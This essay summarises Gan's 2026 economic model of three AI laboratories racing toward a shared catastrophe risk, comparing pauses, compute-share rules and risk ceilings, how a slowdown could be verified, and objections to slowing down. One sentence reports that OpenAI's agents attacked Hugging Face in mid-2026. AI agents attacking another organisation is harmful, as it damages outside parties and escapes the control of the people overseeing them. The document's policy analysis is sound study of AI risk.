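*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. Each year that a laboratory arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

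Let *V* be the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. A rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximise their joint profits would slow development until

*V* = *r*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate. In a race among *N* laboratories, each slows only until

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N*, the number of laboratories, because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The last term is the advantage a laboratory can take from its rivals by arriving first. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the racing figure is 8.25% a month, 33 times the figure under the common rule.

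| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

The last row is the most relevant to a government worried about a foreign rival. With the same year of delay and equally productive safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 2% under the learn-first plan and 47% under the common rule. The common rule does worse because it keeps safety research at 5% of computing power and gives the rest of the freed capacity to customers. In these models, how developers use the extra year matters far more than the delay.

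The comparison is weaker evidence about how much the prize matters. Gan assumed that racing laboratories finish in 18 months and then chose *κ* to reproduce that speed. The prize accounts for about 91% of the difference in risk if he removes it first, but 39% if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates. The model's joint profits also leave out most of what customers and the public would gain or lose.

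A company that slows down alone achieves much less than it would under a rule that slows every company. In Gan's main example, its rivals slow down only partway, and if the prize is small enough, they may respond to modest restraint by speeding up. This supports the argument about competitors that Anthropic made when it revised its safety policy, but it equally supports a common rule.

The White House Accord sets no limit on the speed of development, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Its audits could still make each month of development safer. But even a rule that moved 25% of every laboratory's computing power into safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the laboratories would race faster.

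### Whether anybody can verify a slowdown

A pause helps build trust only if rivals and officials can tell it is real. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under each of the main proposals. Four of these proposals come from the AI Futures Project, and the pause with safety research is a variant suggested in Amodei's essay.

| Rule | Example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
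| **Full pause** | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| **Pause with safety research** | Capability research stops and safety research takes over its computing power | That the new work really is safety research |
| **Minimum shares** | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the developer classifies its computing power |
| **Delay on research models** | Developers do AI research with models that are nine months old | Which model does the research |
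| **Risk ceiling** | 1% existential risk per company per month | The hazard itself |

The full pause is probably the easiest to check. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can distinguish training from serving customers. Even a full pause may be difficult to check in practice, because a model that generates training data for its successor does much the same computation as one that answers customers. An inspector would need records of where the output went to tell the two apart.

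Separating safety research from capability research is much harder. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A company could therefore announce a pause in capability research and continue some of it as safety research, without necessarily lying. A full pause is the easiest kind to verify, but it also slows safety research. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate during a full pause, compared with more than twice its usual rate if the freed computing power goes to safety.

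A risk ceiling targets the danger directly, but assessors would probably disagree about a 1% monthly chance of losing control as widely as experts disagree about the chance of extinction. Officials could enforce a limit on computing power with much less argument, although computing power is a worse proxy for danger.

### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown can cite the 2023 open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that asked for a pause on giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour speed limits in principle, write that this request now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes their judgment somewhat harder to defend, but it was far from a catastrophe, and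 researchers did learn from it.

Foreign competition is a more serious objection. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. A domestic cap could use up that lead while a less careful country continued, and McGinnis doubts that anyone could verify a treaty to prevent this. Gan represents the rival as a deadline and doesn't describe how it would react. If the rival slowed down too, a longer pause would be safe, but if it stole the leader's models or sped up, even 12 months might be too long.

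Slowing down can also increase the danger directly, because if safety research achieves nothing, a slower path only adds months with dangerous models in use. In Gan's scenario, the minimum shares in the table would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A delay on research models that uses up the same year of lead would raise it by 16.8 points, because it adds most of its time near the end, when models are most dangerous. This is a good argument against a slowdown with no plan for using the time, but a weaker one if safety research works even moderately well.

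Another worry is that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so development may leap forward when the pause ends. Gan calculates that a one-year pause at the start would still lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieved nothing, because laboratories would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But this assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month from each step forward. If faster leaps are disproportionately dangerous, a pause could raise the chance of catastrophe, and the law ending it would need to let developers speed up again gradually.
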